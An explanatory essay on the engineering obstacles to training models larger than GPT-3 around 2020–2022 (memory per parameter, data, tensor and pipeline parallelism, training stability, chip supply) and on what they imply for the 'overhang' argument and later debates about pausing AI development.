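# Engineering barriers to very large AI training runs, 2020–2022, and the overhang argument

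## What an overhang is, and what it takes to train a model of GPT-3's size

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Between 2018 and early 2020, language models grew from about 100 million parameters to 17 billion. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-3, which has 175 billion, about ten times as many as any earlier model that used all its parameters on every word. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes training eight versions of increasing size, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Prediction error fell smoothly as the amount of computation grew, with at most a slight departure from the trend at the largest size.

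If error falls this regularly with model size, and if training a larger model takes only more money, then a rich company could already have trained a far more capable system. Writers on AI risk call this situation an overhang. Whether there was an overhang in 2020 depends a good deal on how hard it was to engineer a very large training run.

### The word and its three claims

An overhang is a state in which people could already build much more capable AI with existing resources, but nobody has yet tried. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a July 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, Andy Jones described it as the situation "when you have had the ability to build transformative AI for quite some time" but haven't done so because nobody has realised that it is possible. Then somebody does it, and the result is much more capable than anyone expected. Jones, a machine learning researcher in London,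 feared that the world was already in an overhang and that GPT-3 would set off projects a hundred times larger.

The word had an older use. In AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from a group that studies AI forecasting, it means that enough hardware to run many powerful systems exists before anyone has written the software. The worry there is that one powerful system would soon become a great many, whereas Jones's worry concerns the size of a single training run. Because the two senses caused confusion, contributors to *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023), another LessWrong discussion, tried to settle on one. One of them proposed that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Another wanted separate terms for overhangs before and after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range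 of human abilities. Jones's sense belongs with the "before" kind. Because the first proposal includes the word "quickly", an obstacle that merely slows developers down would shrink the overhang itself. It is better to keep money and time separate when testing the idea against engineering.

The overhang argument can be split into three claims. The first is that much larger models were affordable. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) wrote that trillions of parameters lay within available budgets and would take "merely thousands of GPUs" (graphics processing units, the most common kind of accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks). The second claim is that the larger models would arrive within months. The third claim is that many organisations could build them. Jones expected the big projects at "Google, Facebook and the like", and a commenter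 on his post wrote that competitors could copy OpenAI's work fairly easily if they wished, but warned about how much tweaking such work takes.

About nine months after the post, Jones told a reader who asked whether he had changed his mind that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". He still thought that companies could run AI projects on vastly larger budgets, but he no longer expected a hundredfold increase soon. He also said that "timelines measured in months" could mean 18 months at most. This implies a deadline of January 2022 if he was counting from the post, or about October 2022 if he was counting from the reply, and his wording allows either.

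An engineering obstacle can prevent a larger model, delay it, raise its cost, or limit who can build it. To refute the affordability claim, an obstacle has to prevent the model or push its cost past what a large company would pay. Such an obstacle would have to be severe, because these companies have research budgets of tens of billions of dollars a year. If chips run at half the speed a planner assumed, the same money buys half the computation, and a hundredfold scale-up becomes a fiftyfold one, which is still a large overhang.

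The timing claim is much more fragile, because a delay of a year or two would make it false even if the fix is cheap once found. Jones partly conceded this in the original post. He thought engineers could probably design algorithms to get around the difficulty of linking 500,000 chips, but that validating them might take longer than months.

The breadth claim fails if the work needs skills, software or chips that only a few firms have, regardless of cost. But it can still hold, because firms publish their methods. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, released their code, hoping other groups would use it to train large models.

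If a run crashes dozens of times and still finishes, the crashes are evidence against the timing claim and may add to the cost. They do not show that the model was impossible to build, since the run produced it.

### One training step

Training repeats a single step many thousands of times. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 reads 2,048 tokens at a time, and at every position it computes a probability for each token that might come next, using only the tokens up to that point. Engineers call this the forward pass. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is the next token in the text.

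The loss scores the predictions. At one position it is

loss = −log p(correct token)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The software averages the loss over a batch, meaning all the text that the model processes before its parameters change. GPT-3's batch at full size held 3.2 million tokens, or nearly 1,600 windows.

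The backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that parameter alone increased slightly. It goes through the network's layers in reverse and uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, so those results normally have to stay in memory until they are used.

The optimizer then changes the parameters. In its simplest form it applies

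θ ← θ − η·g

where θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the change. OpenAI used a refinement called Adam. For every parameter Adam keeps a running average of the gradient (m) and another of its square (v), and it moves the parameter by roughly η·m/√v. A parameter whose gradient keeps changing sign therefore moves less than a parameter whose gradient points steadily one way. The cost is memory, since Adam has to store two further numbers for each of the 175 billion parameters.

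GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. At 3.2 million tokens per batch, that makes about 94,000 steps. The true number was somewhat higher, because Brown and colleagues began with batches of 32,000 tokens and enlarged them over the first several billion tokens. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so a thousand chips cannot split the steps among themselves and work through them separately. Most of the engineering difficulty comes from having to divide the work within every step and exchange results before the next one begins.

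Whether a run succeeds depends heavily on some of the settings in that loop, including the learning rate. If the rate is too high, the updates overshoot, and the loss can jump or keep climbing; if it is too low, the run wastes computation. Larger models usually need smaller rates. OpenAI used a peak rate of 0.0006 for its 125-million-parameter model and 0.00006 for the full GPT-3. During the run, OpenAI raised the rate in a straight line over the first 375 million tokens, a phase that engineers call warmup, and then lowered it gradually until it reached a tenth of its peak after 260 billion tokens.

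Gradient clipping limits the length of the gradient, treated as a single vector of all its entries. If the length exceeds a threshold, the software scales the vector down to the threshold without changing its direction. OpenAI set the threshold at 1.0. Clipping limits the damage from a single unusual batch, but it doesn't fix a learning rate that stays too high for thousands of steps.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state: the parameters, the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data. When a machine fails, engineers restart from the latest checkpoint and lose only the steps since then. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, describe doing this while training a model of GPT-3's size at Meta. When the loss diverged, meaning that it rose and training did not recover by itself, they returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate.

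### GPT-3's compute, and why one chip is not enough

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Brown and colleagues estimated GPT-3's with a short sum. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass and brings the total to six. So:

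6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

The sum leaves out attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, because it usually accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

How long 3.14 × 10²³ operations take depends on throughput, the number of operations per second. A chip reaches its rated peak only if its arithmetic units never wait, but in a real run they often wait for data from memory or from other chips. Narayanan and colleagues, working at Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft, ran training steps for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 Nvidia A100 GPUs and got 163 trillion operations per second from each, communication included, or 52 percent of the rated peak. Zhang and colleagues reached up to 147 trillion on the same type of chip, or about 47 percent. Both teams had worked hard on efficiency, so an estimate that assumes rated peak is too optimistic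 by about a factor of two even for very good engineers, and by more for others. Narayanan and colleagues found that splitting the model poorly could halve the throughput again.

A model of GPT-3's size did not fit on any single chip of the period. Its parameters alone fill more than four times the memory of the largest GPU Nvidia then sold, the 80-gigabyte A100, and training also needs memory for the optimizer's averages and the intermediate results. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that, even with enough memory, training the model on one V100, the older Nvidia GPU that OpenAI used for GPT-3, would have taken about 288 years.

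Engineers have since loosened the memory limit. *MegaTrain* (2026) presents a system that trains models of more than 100 billion parameters on one GPU by keeping the parameters in the host computer's memory and streaming them through the GPU as needed. The amount of arithmetic is unchanged, so finishing a run within months still requires many chips. At the speed assumed in the 288-year estimate, a thousand V100s would take about three and a half months if they lost no time to communication or breakdowns.

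OpenAI trained GPT-3 on part of a high-bandwidth cluster that Microsoft provided. Brown and colleagues split the model across GPUs, both within each matrix multiplication and by layer, but they don't report how many V100s they used or how often the run stopped. The paper's list of contributions gives some idea of the labour. Seven of the 31 authors built the large models and the training infrastructure, and six others tuned the clusters to run them efficiently.

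The paper also reports that a bug in the data filter had let some benchmark test passages into the training text, and that the team judged a second run too expensive to be feasible. Jones cites a compute cost of about $5 million, which a company with Google's budget might have paid for a rerun. But a team that can afford only one or two attempts at full size has to find its mistakes on smaller models or during the run, and some mistakes may appear only at full size.

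In 2020, a developer with a large budget still faced four obstacles to training a model much larger than GPT-3. It had to split the model over hundreds of chips without leaving most of them idle, keep training stable for weeks, and obtain the chips when several companies might want them at once. It also had to connect the chips with fast links and repair or replace any that failed during the run. Jones listed two of these as possible constraints, the supply of chips and the links between them, but admitted that he did not know enough about distributed training to judge how serious the links were. He did not list training stability.

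## Three views of what held back larger models

Writers disagreed about how much these obstacles mattered. Some thought rich companies could have overcome them quickly and lacked only the will to spend. Others thought engineering limited the pace, so a bigger budget would not have brought bigger models much sooner. A middle view is that engineering delayed large models and kept most organisations from building them, but did not stop the best-prepared laboratories.

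### Money and conviction as the limit

Jones began *Are we in an AI overhang?* by claiming that GPT-3 was the first AI system of obvious and immediate economic value, which gave executives a reason to want a larger one. He then compared GPT-3's cost with their companies' budgets. He added perhaps another $10 million for labour to the $5 million for compute, guessing from the author list and OpenAI's overall size. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure. Their combined total was $120 billion, which Jones rounded down to $100 billion.

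At GPT-3's prices, 100 times the compute would cost $500 million. Jones allowed for a cost of $1 billion or more, and $1 billion was 2.5 percent of what one of these firms spent in a year. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology he thought was much further from market. He concluded that executives' attitudes were the only obstacle, and that they had to stop thinking of language models as blue-sky research and start thinking about how many quarters away profit was. A commenter argued that even someone who gave the sceptics a 30 percent chance of being right should pay $1 billion for a 70 percent chance of being first into a trillion-dollar market.

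The argument also needs a price for compute. The usual unit is the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, and GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them. Jones assumed V100 GPUs that cost $10,000 each, ran at 30 trillion operations per second (0.03 petaflop/s) and lost their whole value in a year:

$10,000 ÷ 365 days ÷ 0.03 petaflop/s ≈ $900 per petaflop/s-day

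Jones rounded this to $1,000 and then looked for a lower bound. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card, cost $1,000 and could reach 125 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. The same calculation gives about $22, and Jones used $25.

At that price GPT-3 would have cost about $90,000. Jones suspected that "other bottlenecks" kept developers from such efficiency, because otherwise GPT-3 "would've happened much sooner", but he did not identify them. The fortyfold gap between his two prices comes from a chip that costs a tenth as much and runs about four times as fast. To get this saving, a developer would have to solve the engineering problem of making a great many gaming cards work together at their rated peak. His calculations also cover only the purchase of the chips, leaving out the network, the servers, the electricity and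 the time that chips spend waiting for one another.

The affordability claim holds even without the discount. A run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need about 3.6 million petaflop/s-days, which would cost $3.6 billion at the higher price. That is less than a tenth of one firm's annual spending, and Jones put the cost of such a run at about $1 billion. Gwern was more optimistic, estimating in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that models with trillions of parameters would cost between $10 million and $100 million.

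One of Jones's readers objected that if larger models were this cheap, a company as able as Google should already have built one. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses, and the reader wondered what had stopped them, or DeepMind, the London laboratory with the same owner, from training such models privately.

Gwern replied that neither Google Brain nor DeepMind believed in the scaling hypothesis, the idea that simple networks become steadily more intelligent as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Google Brain, Google's own research group, was too practical, and would build something like GShard, a very large translation model, because it expected to use it in Google Translate. DeepMind's leaders expected general intelligence to require something like a copy of the brain, module by module, with researchers inventing and tuning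 each piece. OpenAI had less funding and fewer staff than DeepMind, so it made a startup's bet on an idea that its larger rivals dismissed. Gwern thought those rivals lacked "the courage of their convictions", which no amount of money or GPUs would supply.

The essay gives the same argument at greater length. Gwern wrote that the limiting factor was "less hardware than human". Google Brain and DeepMind had the machines, the budgets and the people. Gwern also quoted Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, who said neural networks had taken so long to succeed because they needed data, compute and somebody convinced that the combination would work.

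Gwern's evidence was that by 26 October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, nobody else had published a model of the same type larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and was older than GPT-3. This does not settle much, because a laboratory that took GPT-3 entirely seriously in June, and then had to write the software, find the chips and run the training for months, would also have had nothing to publish by October.

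Gwern mentioned that copying OpenAI would take "tweaking and special sauce" but did not estimate how much. The conviction argument holds if a few engineers could do the tweaking in a few weeks, but if it would take a large team two years, conviction alone would not have produced a rival to GPT-3 within months.

### Engineering as the pace-setter

Jones's own post contains a good part of the opposing case. Besides money, he considered seven possible limits on larger models. Two of them, the supply of chips and the links between chips, are engineering barriers in the plain sense. The other five are a breakdown of the trend linking size to accuracy, the short stretch of text a model can read at once, a shortage of training text, the cost of running a finished model, and the possibility that competition would wipe out profits.

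On supply, Jones estimated that GPT-3 had taken about 500 GPU-years. A year-long run would therefore need 500 V100s, worth $5 million, which he put at about 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. By his figures, a run 100 times larger would need 50,000 V100s for a year. These would cost $500 million, equal to three months of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Finishing in three months would take 200,000 chips, or a year's sales. Jones wrote that several companies scaling up a hundredfold "could saturate this supply". Nvidia could make more chips, but he thought it would struggle to do so within months.

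He contrasted networking 500 V100s with networking 500,000. By the same arithmetic, 500,000 V100s correspond to a run 1,000 times GPT-3's size, so the contrast overstates the difficulty of the hundredfold run his headline predicted. He did not explain why engineers might need longer than months to validate algorithms for such a network. It is probably because software that works well on 500 chips may fail on 500,000, and the only sure way to find out is to run it on a cluster near that size. In 2020 such a cluster would have cost $5 billion at his prices.

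Jones thought that the limit on text length might also take longer than months to fix. He therefore accepted that three of his seven constraints might cause longer delays than he forecast. He did not think any of the three was certain to bind, but his forecast of "months" could be right only if none of them did.

The reader who asked about Google also suggested an explanation that does not depend on attitudes. Perhaps technical issues prevent large jumps in scale, and engineers can learn how to build a trillion-parameter model only by first building one a tenth as large. This goes further than saying that large runs are hard, since a big enough team can still succeed at a hard task. If engineers learn from each size what they need to know for the next, a developer that skips a size will lack that knowledge however much it spends.

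Gwern's reply did not take up this suggestion, although a footnote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* contains some evidence for it. OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2, changing the network and the game version many times along the way. It then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Rerun needed 20 percent as much training and won 98 percent of its games against the original. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they could not have started with the efficient run, because the first one had taught them how to do it. Gwern cited the case to show that the next model would be cheaper to train, but it also shows that OpenAI needed to learn from the first attempt. The evidence is indirect, since much of the saving came from knowing the right design for one game, and Rerun was not a larger system.

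Later writers made the learning argument while discussing whether governments should pause AI development. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024), a LessWrong post drafted in August 2023, disputes the idea that a pause would simply store up progress and release it all at once. It argues that progress depends on chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, including "better tooling for scaling large ML training runs" and the gathering of very capable people in one place. Demand for all of these would fall during a pause. In many of them, some work also cannot start until other work is finished. Large parts of an overhang might therefore take nearly as long to work through after a pause as they would have taken without one.

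The post's main evidence is the 2023 shortage of AI chips, which concerns supply and is weak evidence about how difficult training is. The post does not use the phrase "learning by doing" or trace any particular chain of dependent tasks. It does add a time limit, since a pause would reduce safety researchers' working time only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most. The writer thought this unlikely, so here too the disagreement is about whether "months" is realistic.

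One commenter answered that if Nvidia released three new generations of chips during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, a given budget would buy 64 times as much compute. Better algorithms might contribute another factor of 64, and growth in spending a factor of 8, for a combined increase of about 32,000 times. The writer replied that Nvidia plans its investment around expected demand, which a pause would reduce. The estimate also leaves out the work of getting a run 32,000 times larger to function, which amounts to assuming that this work takes no time or that somebody can finish it during the pause.

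The clearest statement of the learning argument is in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which compares two simple models of what happens when a leading laboratory stops making its training runs larger and later resumes. In the first, the laboratory catches up with the curve it would have followed. In the second, it continues from where it stopped, at the old rate. If F(t) is the size of the largest run that it would have reached at time t with no pause, and the pause lasts p years, the two models are

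catch-up: F(t)  resumption: F(t − p)

and anything between them has the form F(t − κp), where κ is the share of the pause that the laboratory never recovers. Suppose that its largest runs would have grown fourfold each year and the pause lasts two years. With κ = 0 the first run afterwards is 16 times larger than the last one before. With κ = ½ it is 4 times larger, and with κ = 1 there is no jump at all.

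AI Impacts rejected pure catch-up because laboratories learn by doing. A run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the laboratory had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. AI Impacts answered "I don't know" to the question of how much better, and placed the truth "somewhere in the middle" without giving a value for κ. It also listed questions that would help to estimate κ, such as how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained in 2018 with the same compute would have been, and what would go wrong if a laboratory tried a 10²⁸ run immediately. That run would be more than 30,000 times the size of GPT-3's, so the second question is Jones's question at a larger scale.

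### Engineering as a filter

The filter view is best understood as drawing on what each side concedes. Gwern granted that copying GPT-3 took special sauce, Jones that some fixes would take longer than months, and AI Impacts that a laboratory could recover part of the lost ground.

Training a model of a given size requires software that splits the model efficiently, settings that keep the loss from diverging, and staff who have rescued a failing run before. A laboratory that has just trained a model a tenth of the size already has most of this, so the next size takes it some months of extra work. A newcomer has to develop the expertise itself, hire people who have it, or wait until somebody publishes. Hiring is slow at first because few such people exist. The same obstacle can therefore delay a leader by months and a newcomer by a year or more, even if the two have equal budgets. As code and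 papers spread, training at that size becomes easier, while the leaders face a new obstacle at the next size.

Gwern quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener in support of the conviction argument, but the passage fits the filter view better. Wiener wrote that the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it was possible. Once scientists knew that, he expected others to build it independently within "merely a few years anywhere in the world". Like Gwern, Wiener thought belief mattered more than secrets. But he expected even a project known to be possible to take years, much longer than Jones forecast.

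On this view, very large models were affordable in 2020, and the overhang was real for the few laboratories that had the know-how. The timing claim changes from months to perhaps a year or two. Few organisations could build such models at first, but more could as methods spread. This may not reassure people who worry about AI risk, since a sudden jump by one well-prepared laboratory would be as abrupt as a jump by ten.

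The filter view is weak because it can explain almost anything. It fits a run that finishes, since engineering did not stop the leaders, and also a run that struggles, since engineering delayed them. It needs firmer predictions to be worth holding. A newcomer's first run at a given size should go clearly worse than an experienced laboratory's, and its second should go better than its first. Followers should lag the leader by years at each size, and the lag should shrink as code becomes public. It would count against the view if a well-funded newcomer quickly matched GPT-3 on its first attempt, or if a leader stalled for years over a problem that money and skill could not solve.

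### The overhang claim in the debate over pausing AI

Jones feared that companies might suddenly use resources they already had. Since 2023 the overhang argument has mostly served opponents of a pause, who argue that stopping large training runs would create an overhang and lead to a dangerous jump when the pause ended. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary of one such debate, gives the standard form of the argument, in which a six-month pause might slow research on algorithms slightly but would not slow the improvement of chips, so companies would make "one giant jump" afterwards.

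That summary also mentions engineering, but in a different argument. It reports that most people expected AI companies to need more than six months of preliminary work before training their next big model anyway, which would make a six-month pause useless. If preparation takes that long, companies that prepared during the pause could start training soon after it, while companies that could not prepare would still have that work to do. The size of the jump therefore depends on whether the pause forbids preparation as well as training, and the giant-jump argument assumes that it forbids only training.

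More recent discussions of the overhang argument rarely treat the difficulty of training as a separate factor. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, favours building the ability to slow AI down, but lists overhangs among the ways that restraint could do net harm. He worries that society will not have adapted to the progress that has built up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superhuman AI, reject the argument altogether in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that intelligence probably has thresholds, so steady growth in hardware use would not guarantee gradual change, and that nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe at any speed. They also note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam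 Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then rushed to build far more computing hardware.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses mathematically and assumes that compute, which keeps growing while the laboratory waits, drives the catch-up. After a pause of δ months, the next milestone arrives δ months late, but the laboratory passes later milestones faster than it would have without the pause, so the last one arrives less than δ months late. In the notation above, κ starts at 1 and falls. The paper treats the overhang as a danger mainly if risk rises more than proportionally with speed. It also cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that compute left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended.

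*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) quantifies a similar effect. In its baseline model, the catch-up time is 12 months at the start of a pause that both sides honour, and 5.74 months after 24 months of compliance. Doubling the assumed length of the takeoff period barely changes the second figure (5.80 months). Part of the catching up happens by diffusion, which closes 10.6 percent of the gap between leader and follower each month. That single rate represents everything a follower must learn, and the modellers set it so that a follower starting six months behind needs a year to draw level. If training difficulty rose steeply with scale, a constant rate would overstate how fast the follower catches up.

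*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* separates the size of an overhang from its consumption rate, the speed at which developers use it up. Engineering fits best in these models as part of the consumption rate. Jones's affordability claim concerns the size of the overhang, and his timing claim concerns the rate. A pause model with a realistic rate could show a very large overhang but only a modest jump.

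Politicians and executives may decide whether to pause AI development on grounds other than overhang or engineering. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the reasons that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave against a pause, and neither is among them. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

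The learning argument should have had more force in 2020 than it has in today's pause debate. A company that pauses today has already trained very large models and can keep its experienced staff. In 2020, only OpenAI had trained a model of GPT-3's type and size.

### Where the views part

One dispute is whether difficulty grows with scale. Gwern held that in an important respect it shrinks, because larger networks with more data learn faster, better and "stabler", whereas in most research "small things are hard and large things impossible". One example is OpenAI Five, whose training remained stable with batches of millions of samples. But this claim is about how networks learn, not about the hardware. A cluster with ten times as many chips of the same reliability has ten times as many breakdowns a day, and its chips have to exchange results with more other chips. The mathematics of training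 could therefore get easier while running the cluster gets harder. Gwern's claim about stability is easier to challenge than the claim about hardware, because a single large run whose loss keeps diverging would cast doubt on it.

The views also differ on whether more spending can overcome the engineering difficulty. A commenter on Jones's post suggested that a company unable to link enough chips for a model 100 times larger could instead train 100 models of the ordinary size and combine their answers, though the commenter conceded that the result might not be as good. In a footnote, AI Impacts describes two extremes, one in which a laboratory can convert money efficiently into compute and capability, and one in which spending on a run much larger than any before it brings almost nothing.

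OpenAI's choices suggest that even a laboratory that believed in scaling limited its engineering work. According to Gwern, it built GPT-3 on an early 2018 design mostly because the software was already debugged. However, another of Jones's readers pointed out that Google Brain needed only half a year to train T5, which was about eight times larger than OpenAI's GPT-2. That was fast work by a skilled team, but T5 had 11 billion parameters, and an eightfold increase from GPT-3 would exceed a trillion.

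The hardest dispute to settle is whether difficulty or unwillingness to spend held back larger runs, because the two are not independent. An executive who expects a $1 billion run to fail will refuse to fund it, and to outsiders this looks like a lack of conviction. A cautious research director could also reasonably have waited on scientific grounds. Jones himself noted that OpenAI, in earlier research, had expected the scaling trend to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. Gwern answered that the estimate was vague, since the break could come anywhere between 10,000 and 1,000,000, and that GPT-3 was still on the trend.

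Two years after the post, Gwern reported that both DeepMind and Google Brain had "moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020", DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. Their change of mind makes it possible to test whether reluctance or engineering difficulty held companies back. The time from GPT-3's appearance to a company's decision to build something comparable mostly measures reluctance, and the time from that decision to a finished model mostly measures difficulty. But a half-convinced company will hire slowly and buy too few chips, so some of its reluctance will look like engineering delay.

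## Splitting one model over hundreds of chips

A company building its own GPT-3 had to fit the model onto its chips before training could start. This takes few chips by the standards of a large company. The hard part is dividing the model so that the chips spend their time calculating instead of waiting for one another.

### How much memory training needs

A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take 350 gigabytes (GB) in that format. Training needs eight or nine times as much. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper on saving memory, counted what the Adam optimizer requires under mixed precision. In this usual practice, chips do most of the arithmetic with fast 16-bit numbers but apply the updates in 32 bits, so that small changes don't vanish in rounding. Each parameter needs:

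- 2 bytes for the 16-bit value that the forward and backward passes use
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit master copy, which the optimizer updates
- 8 bytes for Adam's two running averages
- 2 bytes for the gradient

Training takes at least 16 bytes of memory per parameter. GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model of 2019, therefore needs at least 24 GB, although its 16-bit parameters fill only 3 GB.

A figure of 18 bytes per parameter fits BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that BigScience, an open research collaboration, trained in 2022. Hugging Face, whose staff ran the training, reports in *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* that the software added up gradients in 32 bits to keep them precise, so each gradient took 4 bytes instead of 2. The machine learning writer Raschka notes that gradients can use either format depending on the setup, so neither total is wrong. BLOOM's checkpoints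 allow a rough check on the other items. They leave out the gradients, so each checkpoint should take 14 bytes per parameter, or about 2.5 trillion bytes. Hugging Face gives the size as 2.3 terabytes (TB).

At 18 bytes each, 175 billion parameters need 3.15 TB of memory. That takes at least 99 V100s with 32 GB each, or 40 A100s with 80 GB each, even if nothing else uses the chips' memory. At 16 bytes, the minimum is 88 V100s or 35 A100s. At the $10,000 per V100 that Jones assumed, 99 V100s would cost about $1 million.

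These minimums leave no room for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft estimated that GPT-2's activations take about 60 GB with a batch of 32 sequences of roughly a thousand tokens. Storing only some activations and recomputing the rest during the backward pass cuts this to about 8 GB but adds 33 percent to the computation. Even with this saving, a model of 100 billion parameters needs about 60 GB for a batch of 32. The team also saw very large models run out of memory while over 30 percent of it was still free, because the free space was in scattered pieces too small to use.

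### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and runs the forward and backward passes on its own share of the batch. The chips then perform an all-reduce, an exchange that gives each the average of all their gradients. Since every chip applies the same update, the copies stay identical. The chips communicate once per step, and this adds little time if each has plenty of text to process.

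Ordinary data parallelism fails for large models because each chip has to hold a full copy of the model. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that it ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters on a 32 GB GPU. GPT-3 has 125 times as many parameters.

Batch size also limits data parallelism, because each chip needs at least one sequence to process. Narayanan and colleagues give GPT-3's batch size as 1,536 sequences, so data parallelism could have used at most 1,536 GPUs, even with unlimited memory. They say OpenAI used roughly 10,000.

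### Tensor parallelism

A transformer layer consists mostly of multiplications by large matrices of weights. In one half of the layer the chip computes

Y = f(XA), then Z = YB

where X holds the incoming activations, A and B are weight matrices, and f is a simple function that acts on each number separately. To share this between two chips, engineers cut A into a left and a right half. Each chip multiplies the whole of X by its half of A and obtains half of the columns of Y. It can apply f at once, because f never combines two numbers. Engineers cut B into a top and a bottom half, so that each chip's piece of B needs exactly the columns of Y that the chip already has. Each chip ends up with a partial version of Z. The correct Z is the sum of the two, and an all-reduce delivers that sum to both chips. The other half of the layer, attention, is easier to divide because it already consists of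 independent units, or heads, which different chips can take.

Each layer therefore needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and the chips have to finish each exchange before they can use its result. Narayanan and colleagues give the amount of data that each chip exchanges per layer as

8·b·s·h·(t − 1)/t

numbers, where b is the number of sequences that the chips process together, s the tokens per sequence, h the width of the layer and t the number of chips that share it. GPT-3 has s = 2,048 and h = 12,288. With one sequence and eight chips, the formula gives about 176 million numbers, or 350 megabytes (MB) in 16-bit format, for one of GPT-3's 96 layers.

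Nvidia engineers published this way of splitting a transformer in *Megatron-LM* (2019). They trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs, with each chip running at 76 percent of the speed of a single GPU working alone. Their method suits chips joined by very fast links, such as those inside one server. Before GPT-3 appeared, Rajbhandari and colleagues tried the Nvidia software, a leading public tool, on a 40-billion-parameter model spread over two servers. The model was less than a quarter of GPT-3's size, yet each V100 delivered only about 5 trillion operations per second, less than 5 percent of its peak.

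### Pipeline parallelism and the bubble

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers. If GPT-3's 96 layers were split over 12 chips, the first chip would hold layers 1 to 8 and send its output to the second, and so on to the last, which would compute the loss. The gradients would then travel back the same way. Chips exchange data only at the boundaries between their runs of layers. For one GPT-3 sequence, about 50 MB crosses each boundary in each direction, whereas tensor parallelism over eight chips would move about 2.8 GB per chip for the same eight layers. A pipeline can therefore run between servers, where links are slower.

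The weakness of pipeline parallelism is idle time. If the whole batch moves through the pipeline as one block, only one chip works at any moment. *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018), a Google paper, reduced the waste by cutting the batch into microbatches, so that the first chip can start the next microbatch as soon as it has passed one on. But the last chip is still idle until the first microbatch reaches it, and the first chip has to wait for gradients to come back after it finishes its forward work. The next batch can't fill these gaps because the optimizer has to update the parameters before that batch begins, so the pipeline drains at the end of every step.

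This idle time is the bubble. Suppose that the pipeline has p stages and m microbatches, and that a chip needs time t_f for the forward pass and t_b for the backward pass of one microbatch. Each chip then works for m·(t_f + t_b) and stands idle for (p − 1)·(t_f + t_b), so that

idle time ÷ working time = (p − 1)/m

If four chips process eight microbatches and each chip takes one second per microbatch, every chip works for eight seconds but the step takes eleven, 37.5 percent longer than the ideal. If engineers cut the same batch into 32 microbatches of a quarter of a second each, each chip's idle time falls to three quarters of a second, or about 9 percent of its working time. Huang and colleagues instead measure idle time as a share of the whole step, which is (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) for p chips and m microbatches, or 27 percent in the eight-microbatch case. In their tests on a transformer with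 32 microbatches, four times as many chips gave 3.5 times the speed.

Very small microbatches slow training because a GPU does large matrix multiplications more efficiently than small ones. On a single GPU, Narayanan and colleagues got up to 1.3 times the throughput by enlarging the microbatch. For a 91-billion-parameter model, the best compromise was two sequences per microbatch. They also reduced the bubble by interleaving, which means giving each chip several separate groups of layers. In a four-chip pipeline, the first chip might hold layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of 1 to 4. Each visit to a chip is then half as long, so the pipeline fills and drains in half the time, but the data pass through the chips twice, so the chips send twice as much. Interleaving raised throughput by up to 10 percent.

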